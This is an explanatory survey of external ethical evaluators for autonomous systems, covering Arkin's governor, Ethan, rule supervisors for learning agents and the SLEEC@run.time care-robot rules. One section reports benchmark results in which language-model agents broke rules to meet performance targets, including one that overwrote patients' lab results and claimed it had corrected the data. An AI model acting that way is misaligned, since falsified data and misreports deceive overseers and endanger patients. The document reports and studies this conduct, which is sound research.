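# Ethical evaluation of an autonomous system's decisions by an external agent

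## Systems that decide and separate agents that judge their decisions

An autonomous system is one that can act with little or no human supervision. The usual examples are driverless cars, drones and healthcare robots, and Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, add swarms of small robots and mixed disaster-response teams of people and machines. They make decisions that matter morally. A hospital robot, for example, may have to wake a sleeping patient for a meal or release medical data to someone who asks for it. The software that makes such decisions often keeps to a timetable, plans a route or maximises a score, and contains nothing about ethics. One response is to leave that software unchanged and add a separate agent that judges its decisions by an ethical standard and has some power to stop or change them.

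The *deciding system* is the autonomous system being judged, and it does no ethical reasoning itself. The *external evaluator* is the agent that judges its decisions, and may be a program, a person or a language model. Together they form the *combined system*. An evaluator can run on the same machine as the deciding system and still be external, as long as it reaches its verdict by its own process.

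*Ethical reasoning* means using moral considerations, represented as such, to reach or assess a decision. A thermostat that keeps a hospital ward warm is good for the patients, but it does no ethical reasoning because nothing inside it represents their welfare.

### A patient who asks for food

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes. The robot guides patients' exercise, delivers meals according to a dietary plan, and receives heart rate, activity and glucose trends from each patient's smartwatch. One of its social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules covers patients who ask for food outside mealtime. By default, the robot explains why the patient cannot eat now. If the patient's glucose is low, it instead gives them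 a snack their diet allows and informs the nurse.

Suppose the robot's planner works only from the meal schedule, while a separate evaluator also receives the patient's glucose reading. At three o'clock, two hours after lunch ended, the patient asks for something to eat. The planner chooses to refuse and explain why. On most afternoons that is right, since the diet protects the patient's health. But this afternoon the patient's glucose is low, so refusing risks hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), and the robot ought to hand over the snack.

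The evaluator has a fact about the patient and a norm that makes the fact relevant, both of which the planner lacks. Giving the planner the glucose reading alone would change nothing, because no part of the planner connects glucose with food. An engineer could write the exception into the planner. The robot would then do the right thing without an evaluator but, on most accounts, still without ethical reasoning.

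### Moor's four kinds of agent

The standard vocabulary for such differences comes from the philosopher James Moor, whose *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent.

- *Ethical-impact agents* have actions with ethical consequences, intended or not. A computerised watch qualifies if it helps its owner to keep appointments. So do the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need for slave boys as riders.
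- *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, usually as safety or security measures. A cash machine must pay out the right amount, and an aircraft carries devices that warn the pilot when the ground is near.
- *Explicit ethical agents* can identify and process ethical information about varied situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor's illustration is fictional: the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act.
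- *Full ethical agents* can make and often justify ethical judgements across a wide range of situations, and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example.

A single machine can belong to more than one kind, and Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. Some later writers define the kinds slightly differently. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), for instance, defines full moral agents by their capacity to set their own criteria of right and wrong, without mentioning consciousness.

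A deciding system whose choices affect people is always an ethical-impact agent and often an implicit ethical agent as well. For example, somebody set the care robot's meal schedule with the patients' health in mind, so a planner that follows the schedule helps protect their health without representing that goal. By definition, a deciding system is never an explicit ethical agent.

An observer may not be able to tell implicit from explicit ethical agents. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object that Moor's test depends on a machine's internal logic, which is opaque in complex systems. They propose an external test for explicit ethical agency with two conditions. Some theory that marks certain actions as ethical must predict the agent's behaviour better than any rival theory does, and it must be impossible to guarantee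 that the agent will always choose one of those actions. On this view, a floor-cleaning robot that provably never pushes a toddler downstairs is only implicitly ethical, while one that generally avoids doing so through some sensitivity to consequences, but without a guarantee, may be explicitly ethical.

The objection is strong against machine-learning systems, whose workings even their makers struggle to interpret. It is much weaker against a meal scheduler, because anyone with access to the code can confirm that it contains only times and dishes. The proposed replacement also has a drawback, since it makes a lack of guarantees part of the definition of explicit ethical agency.

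### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Evaluators commonly state their standard as a set of norms, each of which obliges, forbids or permits an action under stated conditions. One of the care robot's rules obliges it to suspend the session and alert the nurse if exercise has left a patient with physical problems. Another forbids it to share a patient's medical data if the patient has not consented to their release. A third permits it to start the session with the door open if a patient who likes privacy has agreed to this because the room is too warm.

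Logicians usually define obligation (O), prohibition (F) and permission (P) in terms of one another. An action *a* is forbidden when the agent is obliged not to do it, so F(*a*) is the same as O(not *a*). It is permitted when no norm forbids it, so P(*a*) is the same as not-F(*a*). The rule language of De Sanctis and colleagues relies on the first equivalence, ending every rule in a duty and expressing a prohibition as a duty to refrain. Because permission in this weak sense requires only that no norm forbids the action, an incomplete set of norms permits many actions its writers never considered. Some authors therefore reserve a stronger sense of permission for actions that a norm expressly allows.

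The rule obliges the robot to give the hungry patient the snack when the patient's glucose is low, so the planner's refusal is a breach. If low glucose only lifted the ban on food between meals, the robot would be permitted to give or withhold the snack, and an evaluator would have no grounds to object to the refusal.

Norms can also conflict. For example, one rule may require a door to be open while another requires it to be closed. De Sanctis and colleagues guard against this particular conflict by checking, before the rules are put into use, that the two duties never apply at the same time.

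### When an evaluator can act

An evaluator can act before the deciding system goes into use, before a particular action, while an action is under way, or afterwards. Before deployment, it mainly evaluates how the system decides rather than any single decision. Abeywickrama and colleagues list formal verification (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification) and testing among the available techniques. Another is measurement. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for the ethical evaluation of AI agents, scores agents on dimensions such as harm avoidance, transparency and respect for the user's control. A tester who tried the meal planner on a patient with low glucose would find the fault before anyone went hungry, but the difficulty is thinking of that case. Abeywickrama and colleagues stress that autonomous systems meet people and surroundings that designers can hardly anticipate in full.

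Judging each action before it happens avoids that need to foresee cases, though the evaluator still needs a standard that covers them. The best-known design is the *ethical governor*, a software module that checks proposed actions before the system carries them out. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the first one to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed it for autonomous weapons. This governor intercepted signals from the weapon's planning software. When the signals involved lethal force, it gathered evidence and checked the proposed action against a list of prohibitions and obligations.

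Having a separate agent judge decisions adds delay, and the acceptable delay depends on the task. Dennis and Fisher point out that an adviser to a committee may have minutes, whereas a robot that must prevent a collision has a fraction of a second. The care robot's enforcement software took 76 milliseconds on average to turn a change in conditions into an instruction, which is fast enough for a question about a snack.

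Some decisions only go wrong as they are carried out, so the evaluator has to keep monitoring them. An exercise session, for example, can be proper at the start and harmful ten minutes later. *Copewell* (2026), a design for mental-wellness support by several cooperating AI agents, includes an "Ethics Supervisor" that monitors the other agents' output and redirects a conversation when it drifts from emotional support towards diagnosis.

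After a decision, an evaluator can work from records. Dennis and Fisher mention the *ethical black box*, a recorder that would let investigators reconstruct a robot's decision after something has gone wrong. This is too late to help the patient who had no snack at three o'clock, but it may help later patients. If the result of a decision is still reversible, a late evaluation can also change the outcome. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that carry out research. When an agent declares its work finished, the monitor can reopen the run because nobody has relied on the result yet.

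### What powers an evaluator can have

The weakest power is to *report*. The evaluator sends its verdict to someone else, perhaps the nurse, and the planner's refusal stands until that person intervenes.

A *veto* stops a proposed action without supplying another, so it suits cases in which doing nothing is acceptable, such as not firing a weapon. It works poorly for the hungry patient, who needs food. The evaluator can block the refusal, but a planner that works only from the schedule will propose it again.

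An evaluator that can *choose among options* does better, provided one of them is good. Dennis and Fisher describe Ethan, a program that ranked plans for unmanned aircraft by the principles each would violate and selected a plan that violated one only when the alternatives were worse. They also discuss robots whose control software passed a short list of actions to an ethical layer, and observe that the software was already implicitly using ethical considerations when it drew up the list. The same would hold for the care robot. If its planner offers only a refusal in English and a refusal in Italian, the evaluator's choice makes little difference.

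The greatest of these powers is to *substitute an action* that the deciding system never proposed. In the design by De Sanctis and colleagues, the evaluator sends the robot tasks that override those already planned, and the robot's own software carries them out. Substitution therefore depends on what the robot can do. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) draws the practical consequence that if a care robot can detect that a patient is unwell, the duty of care means it should also have some way to summon help.

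Working systems combine these powers. Arkin's governor vetoed any proposal that broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet. When a proposal passed, the governor searched for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage.

### Systems that can reason about ethics

Many present AI systems can reason about ethics. A large language model can discuss the hungry patient and will probably recommend the snack. The argument for an external evaluator is clearest for systems that cannot reason about ethics, but it also applies to systems whose ethical reasoning does not govern their decisions.

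The 2026 version of *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language models on 40 simulated office and laboratory tasks in which a performance target conflicted with a rule. In one task, an agent had to recruit at least fifty eligible patients for a clinical trial from a database that held only thirty. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the twenty-five ineligible patients and reported that it had corrected the data. The share of runs with serious violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

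The researchers then asked each model, in a separate session, to judge its own runs. Grok 4.20 rated 46 of its 49 violations as unethical, and even the lowest-scoring model rated 14 of its 23 as unethical. These verdicts show that the ability to judge a violation did not prevent the models from committing it, though they do not prove that the same consideration was present while the models were acting.

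*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested the gap between judgement and choice more directly, on small open models. Each of 248 scenarios came in two forms. In one, the model was the person who had to choose, and in the other it judged what that person should do. One model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, took the option it had judged wrong in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed screening, more often than in matched scenarios without the pressure. The models reasoned in writing before giving their judgements but gave their choices as a single letter, so some of the gap may come from choosing without that reasoning. Training also affected the gap. Of two models built on the same Llama 3.1 weights, the test detected a gap in Meta's but not in Tulu 3, from the institute Ai2.

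*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* gives a reason to doubt that asking such a model to check itself would work. An agent that reviews its own work while still pursuing the target that misled it brings the same bias to the review. The argument is about research quality, not morality, but it applies wherever a target distorts judgement. The definition of a deciding system needs a small extension to cover models like this, which can reason about ethics but don't do so when they choose.

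### Good behaviour and ethical action

Suppose the evaluator overrides the refusal and the patient gets the snack. Once someone has chosen a moral standard, testing can largely settle whether the combined system's behaviour meets it. De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 simulated cases, and in every one the evaluator produced the duty that the rules required. This shows that the evaluator followed the rules but cannot show that the rules are good, for which the researchers relied on interviews with four experts.

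Test results do not settle whether the combined system *acts ethically*. A fixed table of conditions and actions might feed the patient correctly every time without any moral consideration, and an evaluator that weighed the patient's welfare carefully could still let the refusal stand because of a faulty glucose reading. Moor distinguishes between acting "from" ethics and acting merely "according to" it, and the literature disagrees about which of these an evaluator makes possible. Dennis and Fisher list Arkin's governor as explicit ethical reasoning, while Dyrkolbotn and colleagues class an unmanned vehicle paired with that governor as an implicit ethical agent.

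## Judging decisions by explicit rules

One way to build an external evaluator is to write the moral standard as rules and have a program apply them. Arkin's ethical governor did this, and later designs keep the idea but change how the program handles conflicts, exceptions and situations in which every option breaks a rule.

### Arkin's governor

Arkin named the governor after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine running within safe bounds. When the weapon's planning software proposed to use lethal force, the governor first turned sensor readings and mission data into simple logical statements, for instance that a target stood near a hospital. It then compared these statements with its rules. Prohibitions came largely from the laws of war, and obligations came from the orders for a particular mission. The governor stopped the action if any prohibition applied. If none did, it allowed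 the action only if an obligation called for force. Because the governor examined only proposals, an obligation could not start an attack. After a veto, the robot went on with its mission, and the governor reported which rules had blocked the action so that the planning software or a human commander could look for an alternative.

All of this depends on the logical statements being true. Arkin's group stated a major assumption that the system could identify targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies built in this assumption by supplying the necessary facts in advance. For example, one of the governor's rules prohibited an attack if the system had identified a target and the target was close to a cultural landmark. If the map omitted the landmark, the governor would treat the second condition as false and let the attack proceed, even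 though it had applied its rules correctly. The design excluded targets identified with less than a set level of certainty, but that safeguard works only if the measure of certainty is reliable.

Arkin later moved the design into healthcare. Dennis and Fisher describe a version that judges the behaviour of two humans, a person with Parkinson's disease and their caregiver, as they talk. Patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss the usual non-verbal cues and the relationship can suffer. The software again turns what it observes, such as a raised voice, into logical statements and applies rules to them. The rules select a spoken comment or a gesture rather than a veto.

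### Ethan and the least bad plan

An aircraft that is running out of fuel has to land somewhere, even if landing at any available site would break a rule. A veto alone can't choose among those sites. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed Ethan for such cases in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. The agent that flies the aircraft ranks the route planner's proposals ethically, so the ranking is inside that agent but still external to the planner.

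In normal operation the aircraft follows prepared plans, which the designers assume to be ethical and have checked against the rules of the air. The ranking is used only when no prepared plan applies, or when the aircraft has tried one and it failed. A planner then supplies new plans and labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. Every concern has a rank for the current phase of flight, and a higher rank means a more serious violation.

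Ethan in effect compares two plans from the gravest rank downwards. At the first rank where they violate different numbers of concerns, the plan with fewer violations is the more ethical. In the low-fuel scenario the planner returned three landing sites:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk (rank) |
|---|---|
| Field with people in it | Collision with people (5), low flying (2) |
| Field with power lines | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), collision with objects on the ground (3), low flying (2), damage to own aircraft (1) |
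| Empty public road | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), low flying (2) |

The field with people is ruled out at rank 5. The other two sites tie at rank 4, but only the field with power lines has a violation at rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

Under this ordering, no number of minor violations can outweigh a more serious one. Ethan also records only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly. If the planner attached the label "collision with people" to a plan with a remote chance of hitting one person, that plan would rank as worse than one certain to destroy a power station. The designers kept the ordering simple partly so that they could prove properties of it.

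They used model checking, which explores every possible run of a program or model and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), the checker works on the agent's actual code before the agent runs it, so it does not slow the agent down.

Dennis and colleagues checked a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn, but the aircraft has turned right and the danger remains. The planner now offers a left turn, an emergency landing and a return to base. Four concerns are at stake: the right-turn rule (φ1), the rule against flying below 500 feet (φ2), collision with objects on the ground (φ3) and collision with another aircraft (φ4). The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and explored every order in which the aircraft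 might try the plans. It proved one property for each concern. The property for φ3 was:

□(B concern(φ3) → B others-violate(φ3, φ4))

The box means "always" and B means "the agent believes". Whenever the agent believes its chosen plan risks hitting something on the ground, it also believes every untried plan carries that risk or the more serious risk of hitting an aircraft. Each proof covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds.

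The proofs are therefore about the agent's beliefs. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) likewise say of their later result that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proofs do not show that the planner labelled the plans correctly, and in the original study the researchers wrote the planner's answers themselves for each scenario. The proofs also do not show that the ranks are right or that no better plan exists.

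The designers also left open how well the method would scale. They assumed that they knew every context in advance and that the aircraft was in only one at a time. If two contexts overlapped, each with its own ranking, a concern from one might not be ranked against a concern from the other. The agent would then have no basis for choosing between plans that each violated one of those concerns.

### A supervisor for learning agents

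A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It typically stores what it has learned as expected scores for actions, which contain no rules that an engineer could read or rank. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) leave these scores unchanged and add a *normative supervisor* to the agent's control loop.

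The supervisor reasons in *defeasible deontic logic*. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, and "defeasible" means that a conclusion can fail when there is evidence against it. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, introduces it with traffic law. A driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. The logic has three kinds of rule for such cases:

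- A *strict rule* has no exceptions. Turning right always counts as proceeding.
- A *defeasible rule* holds unless something defeats it. A red light normally obliges the driver not to proceed.
- A *defeater* blocks a conclusion without establishing one of its own. The permission to turn right lifts the ban for drivers who can turn safely, but it doesn't oblige anyone to turn.

A human driver understands without being told that the permission is an exception to the ban. The software needs the strict rule to connect the two, and further rules to define "safe", for example that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

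Each time the agent has to act, the supervisor goes through the following steps:

1. It describes the current state as a list of facts, such as where nearby objects are.
2. It adds the norms, written as rules, and a constraint that the agent can perform only one action at a time. Logicians call the resulting set of facts and rules a *theory*.
3. A theorem prover derives from the theory which actions the norms forbid.
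4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent takes the best-scoring action that remains.

If the norms forbid every action, a separate routine scores how much of the norm system each action would violate and recommends the one that violates the least. The supervisor can therefore recommend an action in the situation for which Ethan was designed, and it does not need a model of how the agent's actions will affect the world.

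Neufeld tested the supervisor on a small version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player earns 200 extra points for eating a ghost that has turned blue. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent. They also stated that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Some agents learned from the game's rewards alone. Others also received a penalty in training whenever the theorem prover found that they had chosen a forbidden action. Neufeld then ran each agent for 1,000 games, with and without the supervisor filtering its actions:

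| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Rewards only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Rewards and penalties | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Rewards and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The supervisor stopped the reward-trained agent from eating ghosts, but the agent then played badly because its learned strategy depended on actions it could no longer take. Neufeld compares it to a car that has to turn back on reaching a private road, when it could have taken another route from the start. Penalties in training taught the agent to plan around the norms but did not make it reliable. The agent with both the penalties and the supervisor won the most games and had the highest average score. It broke the norm only once in 1,000 games, when Pac-Man accidentally ate a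 ghost by colliding with it just as it turned blue.

Neufeld then added a norm that explicitly permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts. Agents trained with penalties under the enlarged set of norms ate 0.851 ghosts per game, the same number as the agent trained on rewards alone, so the added permission had removed the entire effect of the other norms.

The penalties also failed to distinguish between some violations. Many moral codes include duties that arise only after someone has broken another duty, such as the duty to apologise for a broken promise. Suppose an agent ought to do *a*, and if it does not do *a*, it ought to do *b* and not *c*. Since the agent can perform only one action at a time, the duty to do *a* rules out both *b* and *c*. The agent receives the same penalty for either, so it has no reason to learn the fallback duty. Later work addresses this and related problems. *Learning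 Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) adds a technique that counts violations, and *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) reports case studies in which agents handled fallback duties, exceptions and duties with time limits.

The basic design can be built with different logics. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) presents a version of the Pac-Man supervisor built in *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of statements that satisfy all the rules. One variant forbade Pac-Man from standing still where a ghost could run into him and be eaten.

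### Monitoring a chatbot

*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor for customer-service chats that is also based on answer set programming. It is meant to check whether the answers customers receive, from a chatbot or a human employee, comply with the company's code of conduct. Text is harder to judge by rules than a list of landing sites, because a program must first work out what the text asserts.

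The monitor divides the work among several small programs. One extracts the answer from the chat window and another translates it into logical facts. An evaluator applies the rules to those facts and gives a verdict with its justification, and the last program alerts whoever gave the answer. In the paper's example, a customer asks about the features of a product and the chatbot replies that it is environmentally friendly. The translator turns the reply into the fact *environmentally_friendly(productX)*, which the evaluator's knowledge base lists as a sensitive slogan. The relevant rule is:

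*unethical(V) :- answer(V), sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V)*

An answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan and the program cannot prove that the slogan is relevant. The evaluator has no information about relevance, so it treats the slogan as irrelevant and judges the answer unethical. If someone adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the evaluator no longer reaches that verdict.

The example shows how much the verdict depends on what is in the knowledge base. A customer who asks about a product's features might well want to know about its effect on the environment, but the researchers stipulate that the slogan is irrelevant. The rule also does not depend on whether the claim is true, which many people would consider the more important ethical question.

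Dyoub and colleagues do not expect anyone to write all the rules in advance, because codes of conduct consist of broad principles such as honesty and confidentiality. When the evaluator reaches no verdict, a human expert labels the case as ethical or unethical and supplies any information needed. A learning program then derives a general rule from the labelled case and adds it to the knowledge base. The program learned the slogan rule this way. People can read these rules, which is an advantage over a trained classifier, but an expert's mistake can become a rule for later cases. The researchers had tried the prototype on only a very small set of examples, and the translator could handle only simple sentences.

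### Default duties and exceptions in SLEEC@run.time

The care robot's evaluator is a more recent and more thoroughly tested design. De Sanctis and colleagues published it in April 2026 under the name SLEEC@run.time. Its rules have a default duty followed by any number of exceptions in a fixed order:

```
IF trigger THEN default duty
UNLESS exception 1 IN WHICH CASE duty 1
UNLESS exception 2 IN WHICH CASE duty 2
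```

Conditions can combine several facts with AND, OR and NOT, and a duty can require several actions at once. A rule can apply only within a certain scope, such as mealtime or training time. A duty can have a delay, or a deadline with a fallback. For example, the robot has five minutes to wake a patient gently for a meal, and if it fails, it must alert the nurse.

Later exceptions take priority over earlier ones. If the trigger and both exceptions are true, the robot has only duty 2 under that rule. The formal version of the rules adds that an exception counts only if every earlier exception is also true, so if exception 2 is true but exception 1 is false, the default duty stands.

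The robot's exercise rule shows the effect. When a patient is not exercising, the robot by default shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to continue. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse. But if a patient has completed every repetition and strained a shoulder, the first exception is false, so the later ones do not apply and the rule calls for the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order deliberately, so that the robot could tell a lack of motivation from an injury and would not interrupt sessions needlessly. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary software. This works only if someone has made sure that the software handles them.

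The rules run as an *abstract state machine*, a formal model of computation that applies a set of if-then updates at each step. The evaluator runs this machine inside a repeating cycle that engineers of self-adapting software call *monitor, analyse, plan, execute*. All four stages use shared knowledge, such as which sensor reading corresponds to which condition in the rules.

The rule about food outside mealtimes has one exception:

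```
IF patient asks for food AND it is outside mealtime
   THEN explain the refusal
UNLESS glucose is low
   IN WHICH CASE give an approved snack AND tell the nurse
```

Suppose first that the patient asks for food at three o'clock with normal glucose. The monitor collects the request, the time and the smartwatch reading, and converts them into conditions: the patient has asked for food, it is not mealtime, and glucose is not low. The analysis stage finds that the trigger is true and the exception is false. The planning stage therefore produces the default duty, and the execution stage turns it into a task for the robot, which tells the patient why they cannot eat yet. The meal planner would have done the same anyway.

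If everything else is the same but the patient's glucose is low, the trigger and the exception are both true, so the second duty replaces the first. The execution stage sends the robot two tasks: handing over a snack that the diet allows and informing the nurse. The robot carries them out once it can safely switch tasks.

Unlike Arkin's governor, the evaluator derives a duty from the situation and imposes it without examining the planner's proposal. This lets it deal with omissions as well as bad proposals. If the planner had ignored the request, the patient would still receive the snack. De Sanctis and colleagues call any state that triggers a rule "ethics-critical". Carrying out the duty returns the system to what they call an "ethics-respectful" state.

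The rule does not specify what glucose level counts as low, so somebody has to choose a number, just as the published model defines a room as too warm at 26 °C. A patient whose reading is just above that number gets an explanation, while a patient just below it gets a snack. Defining the conditions is therefore part of the moral judgement, but a person who reviews only the wording of the rules will not see those definitions.

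### Tests of SLEEC@run.time

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for the care robot and generated 750 test cases with random values for the conditions. A small wheeled robot stood in for the humanoid. Software on this robot supplied simulated sensor readings and recorded the tasks it received back, while the evaluator ran on a separate computer over a local wireless network. The evaluator imposed the expected duty in all 750 cases.

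The delay averaged 76.1 milliseconds and never exceeded 104. The rule engine took 1.68 milliseconds on average, and passing messages and preparing requests took most of the rest.

To test how the design would handle more rules, the researchers generated 110 artificial rule sets, the largest with 60 rules of 20 clauses each (a clause is a default duty or an exception). The rule engine's running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses (the fitted exponent was 2.07), so doubling the clauses makes the engine take about four times as long. This matters little at present, because the largest published rule set they used for comparison, for a car, has 39 rules, and the engine handled an artificial set of similar size in about 15 milliseconds. Running time could become a problem if designers tried to cover a whole hospital with one set of rules.

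The team also ran the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, which carried out the correct duty as conditions changed. The prototype does not yet implement the delays and deadlines in the rules, such as the five-minute limit on waking a patient.

### Correct execution and correct rules

The perfect score shows that the translation into a state machine preserved the rules and that the rest of the software passed on the right conditions and duties. A mistake at any of these points could leave a patient without a snack. The score cannot show that the rules are good, because the researchers worked out the expected duty in each test case from the same nine rules and the formal meaning of their exceptions.

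Suppose the writers had reversed the food rule by mistake, so that the robot refused food to patients with low glucose and gave snacks to everyone else. The expected duties would have been reversed too, and a working evaluator would still have scored 750 out of 750.

A less artificial case occurs in the real rule set, where the robot reminds patients to eat if they are not ready at mealtime. The exceptions apply, in order, when the patient is asleep, in REM sleep (the stage in which most dreaming happens) and at risk of hypoglycaemia. The last exception requires the robot to alert the nurse. Since each exception counts only if the conditions for the earlier ones are also met, a patient who is awake, late for lunch and at risk of hypoglycaemia gets a reminder, and the nurse gets no alert. The writers may have intended this, since the patient needs to eat, but a nurse might disagree. The test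 counts the reminder as correct in either case.

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts, who did not always agree but generally found the rules clear and correct. After the interviews, the researchers revised the rules and added one on patients who complain of being tired. The four experts were all academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules. They were qualified to spot a badly formed rule, but it is less clear that they knew what a diabetic patient or a ward nurse would consider acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that the rules may be incomplete or wrong.

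*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* relates the difference to a traditional distinction in software engineering. *Verification* checks whether engineers have built the system correctly, and *validation* checks whether they have built the correct system. The paper's example of verification without validation is a robot governor that used Asimov's three laws as a test code of ethics. By checking every possible ranking of two or three candidate tasks, the researchers proved that the governor chose a task that broke the third law, which tells a robot to protect itself, only when every alternative broke the first or second. The proof holds whether or not Asimov's laws are a good code for robots, and the paper says they have obvious shortcomings.

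The same paper argues against relying on the approval of the people affected by the rules to settle the matter, using a case from the researchers' own work. They had programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and, among other things, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The house was on fire at night, and people could get out only if they could see. The researchers gave the occupants' safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lighting uses energy.

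The house did not evacuate its occupants because the principle ruled out the plan. Turning on the lights would let people see, leave and reach safety, but having the lights on counted as a bad consequence, though a trivial one, because it used energy. The plan therefore used a bad consequence as a means to a good one, which the principle forbids. The software had applied the principle exactly as written. Each value and causal link looked reasonable separately, and the paper suggests that many people would have approved them without noticing the problem. The developers could not agree on a remedy at the time. The paper leans towards treating energy use as a separate result of having the lights on, so that the bad consequence is no longer a step on the way to safety.

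The researchers exposed the fault by checking a concrete requirement that they had not derived from the principle, that the house should always evacuate in a fire. They used similar checks on an unmanned aircraft that had to make an emergency landing. They decided in advance how it should choose among four sites, then used model checking to confirm that it did so for every combination of available sites. For example, it landed on a public road only when no empty field was available. The same method could test the care robot's rules if nurses and patients, without seeing the rules, wrote down what the robot should do in a range of situations. It would find faults only in the situations they included, and they would have to agree on the answers.

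## Judging decisions by predicted consequences and by weighed reasons

Ethan could rank landing sites only because someone had already labelled each site with the harms it risked. A *consequence engine* instead predicts such harms by simulating each action before the robot takes it. Other evaluators use moral reasons to determine what a robot may do. These reasons can outweigh one another, and people can correct them case by case.

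### How a consequence engine works

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, describe an engine that runs alongside a robot's ordinary controller, which can also work without it. The engine repeats the following steps:

1. It lists the actions the robot could take next.
2. It simulates each action together with the expected movements of people and other robots nearby.
3. It scores how dangerous each simulated outcome is for everyone involved.
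4. It combines the scores for each action.
5. It passes the results to the controller, which takes the best action.

In their example, a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole. Suppose the robot also has a task, which is to reach a point beyond the hole, and that each metre still to go adds 1 to the cost of an action:

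| Action | Metres still to go | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Ahead | 2 | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| Ahead right | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Stand still | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |

Without the engine, the robot would move ahead left, which is safe for it and brings it closest to its destination. But moving ahead right has the lowest total cost, so the robot leaves its route and bumps into the person before the person reaches the hole.

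The result depends on the weights. If danger to the person counted half as much, the penalty would be 6 for ahead left and 8 for ahead right, and the robot would keep to its route while the person fell in. Choosing the weights is therefore a moral decision, like choosing the glucose level that the care robot treats as low.

Winfield and colleagues also give a simple rule that needs no weights. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action least dangerous to the person. This rule also selects ahead right, but its drawback is that the slightest difference in the person's safety outweighs any danger to the robot. The engine on the real robot compared about 30 actions using a sum, in which one term drew the robot towards its goal and a stronger one drew it towards anyone in danger.

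### Tests with one and two people in danger

The first tests used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One carried out the engine's choices, and others stood in for people. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, that the stand-ins could not detect. They turned away from obstacles, so the engine's robot could save one by moving into its path. Every half-second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for each possible action.

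On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one "person" was heading for the hole, the robot rescued them in every run. The researchers then sent two "people" towards the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, the robot rescued at least one in about 58%, both in 9%, and neither in about 42%.

Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, describes a run in which the robot tried to save two people and reached neither. Its engine did not favour either rescue and chose again every half-second with no memory of its last choice, so the robot kept switching between them. Its successes were largely due to luck. Small differences in starting times and positions sometimes made one person's danger show up first, and the robot went to that person. Winfield and colleagues could easily have added a tie-breaking rule, but they deliberately left it out because they thought such a rule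 should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, moved the idea to NAO robots, which are small humanoids, and used Asimov's laws as the test code. Their evaluator scored each simulated outcome by how far the person and the robot would each end up from a dangerous place:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

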